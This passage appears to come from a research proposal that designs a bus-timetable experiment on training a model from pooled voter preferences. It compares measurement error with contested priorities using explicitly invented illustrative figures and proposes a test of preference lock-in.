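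For each group of voters, the researchers would calculate how far the model's timetables fell short of the best ones it could have produced for that group as a whole, using the true waiting times. Comparing the mixed group's result with each person's favorite timetable would be unfair, since no single timetable could be everyone's favorite. These invented figures show what different explanations would predict for the share of the achievable benefit lost:

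| Explanation | Agreed, true figures | Contested, true figures | Agreed, misleading figures | Contested, misleading figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only measurement matters | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Only contestedness matters | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Each makes the other worse | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Researchers should also vary how much each side cares, since the theory of pooled preferences predicts the greatest losses when a minority cares much more than the majority. For example, one version could include a few people who depend on the bus every day and many who rarely take it. Comparing copies of the model saved throughout training would show whether any difference grew with optimization pressure. The experiment couldn't reproduce the stakes of a bail decision, so the survey would still be necessary.

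The same setup could test the lock-in claim. Researchers could train a model on votes from people who care about the average wait, switch to votes from people who care about the longest wait, and count the training steps the model needs to match one trained on the second group's votes from the start. To check whether contestedness made the difference, they could compare that count with the number of steps a model needs to recover from misleading figures when its voters' priorities haven't changed.
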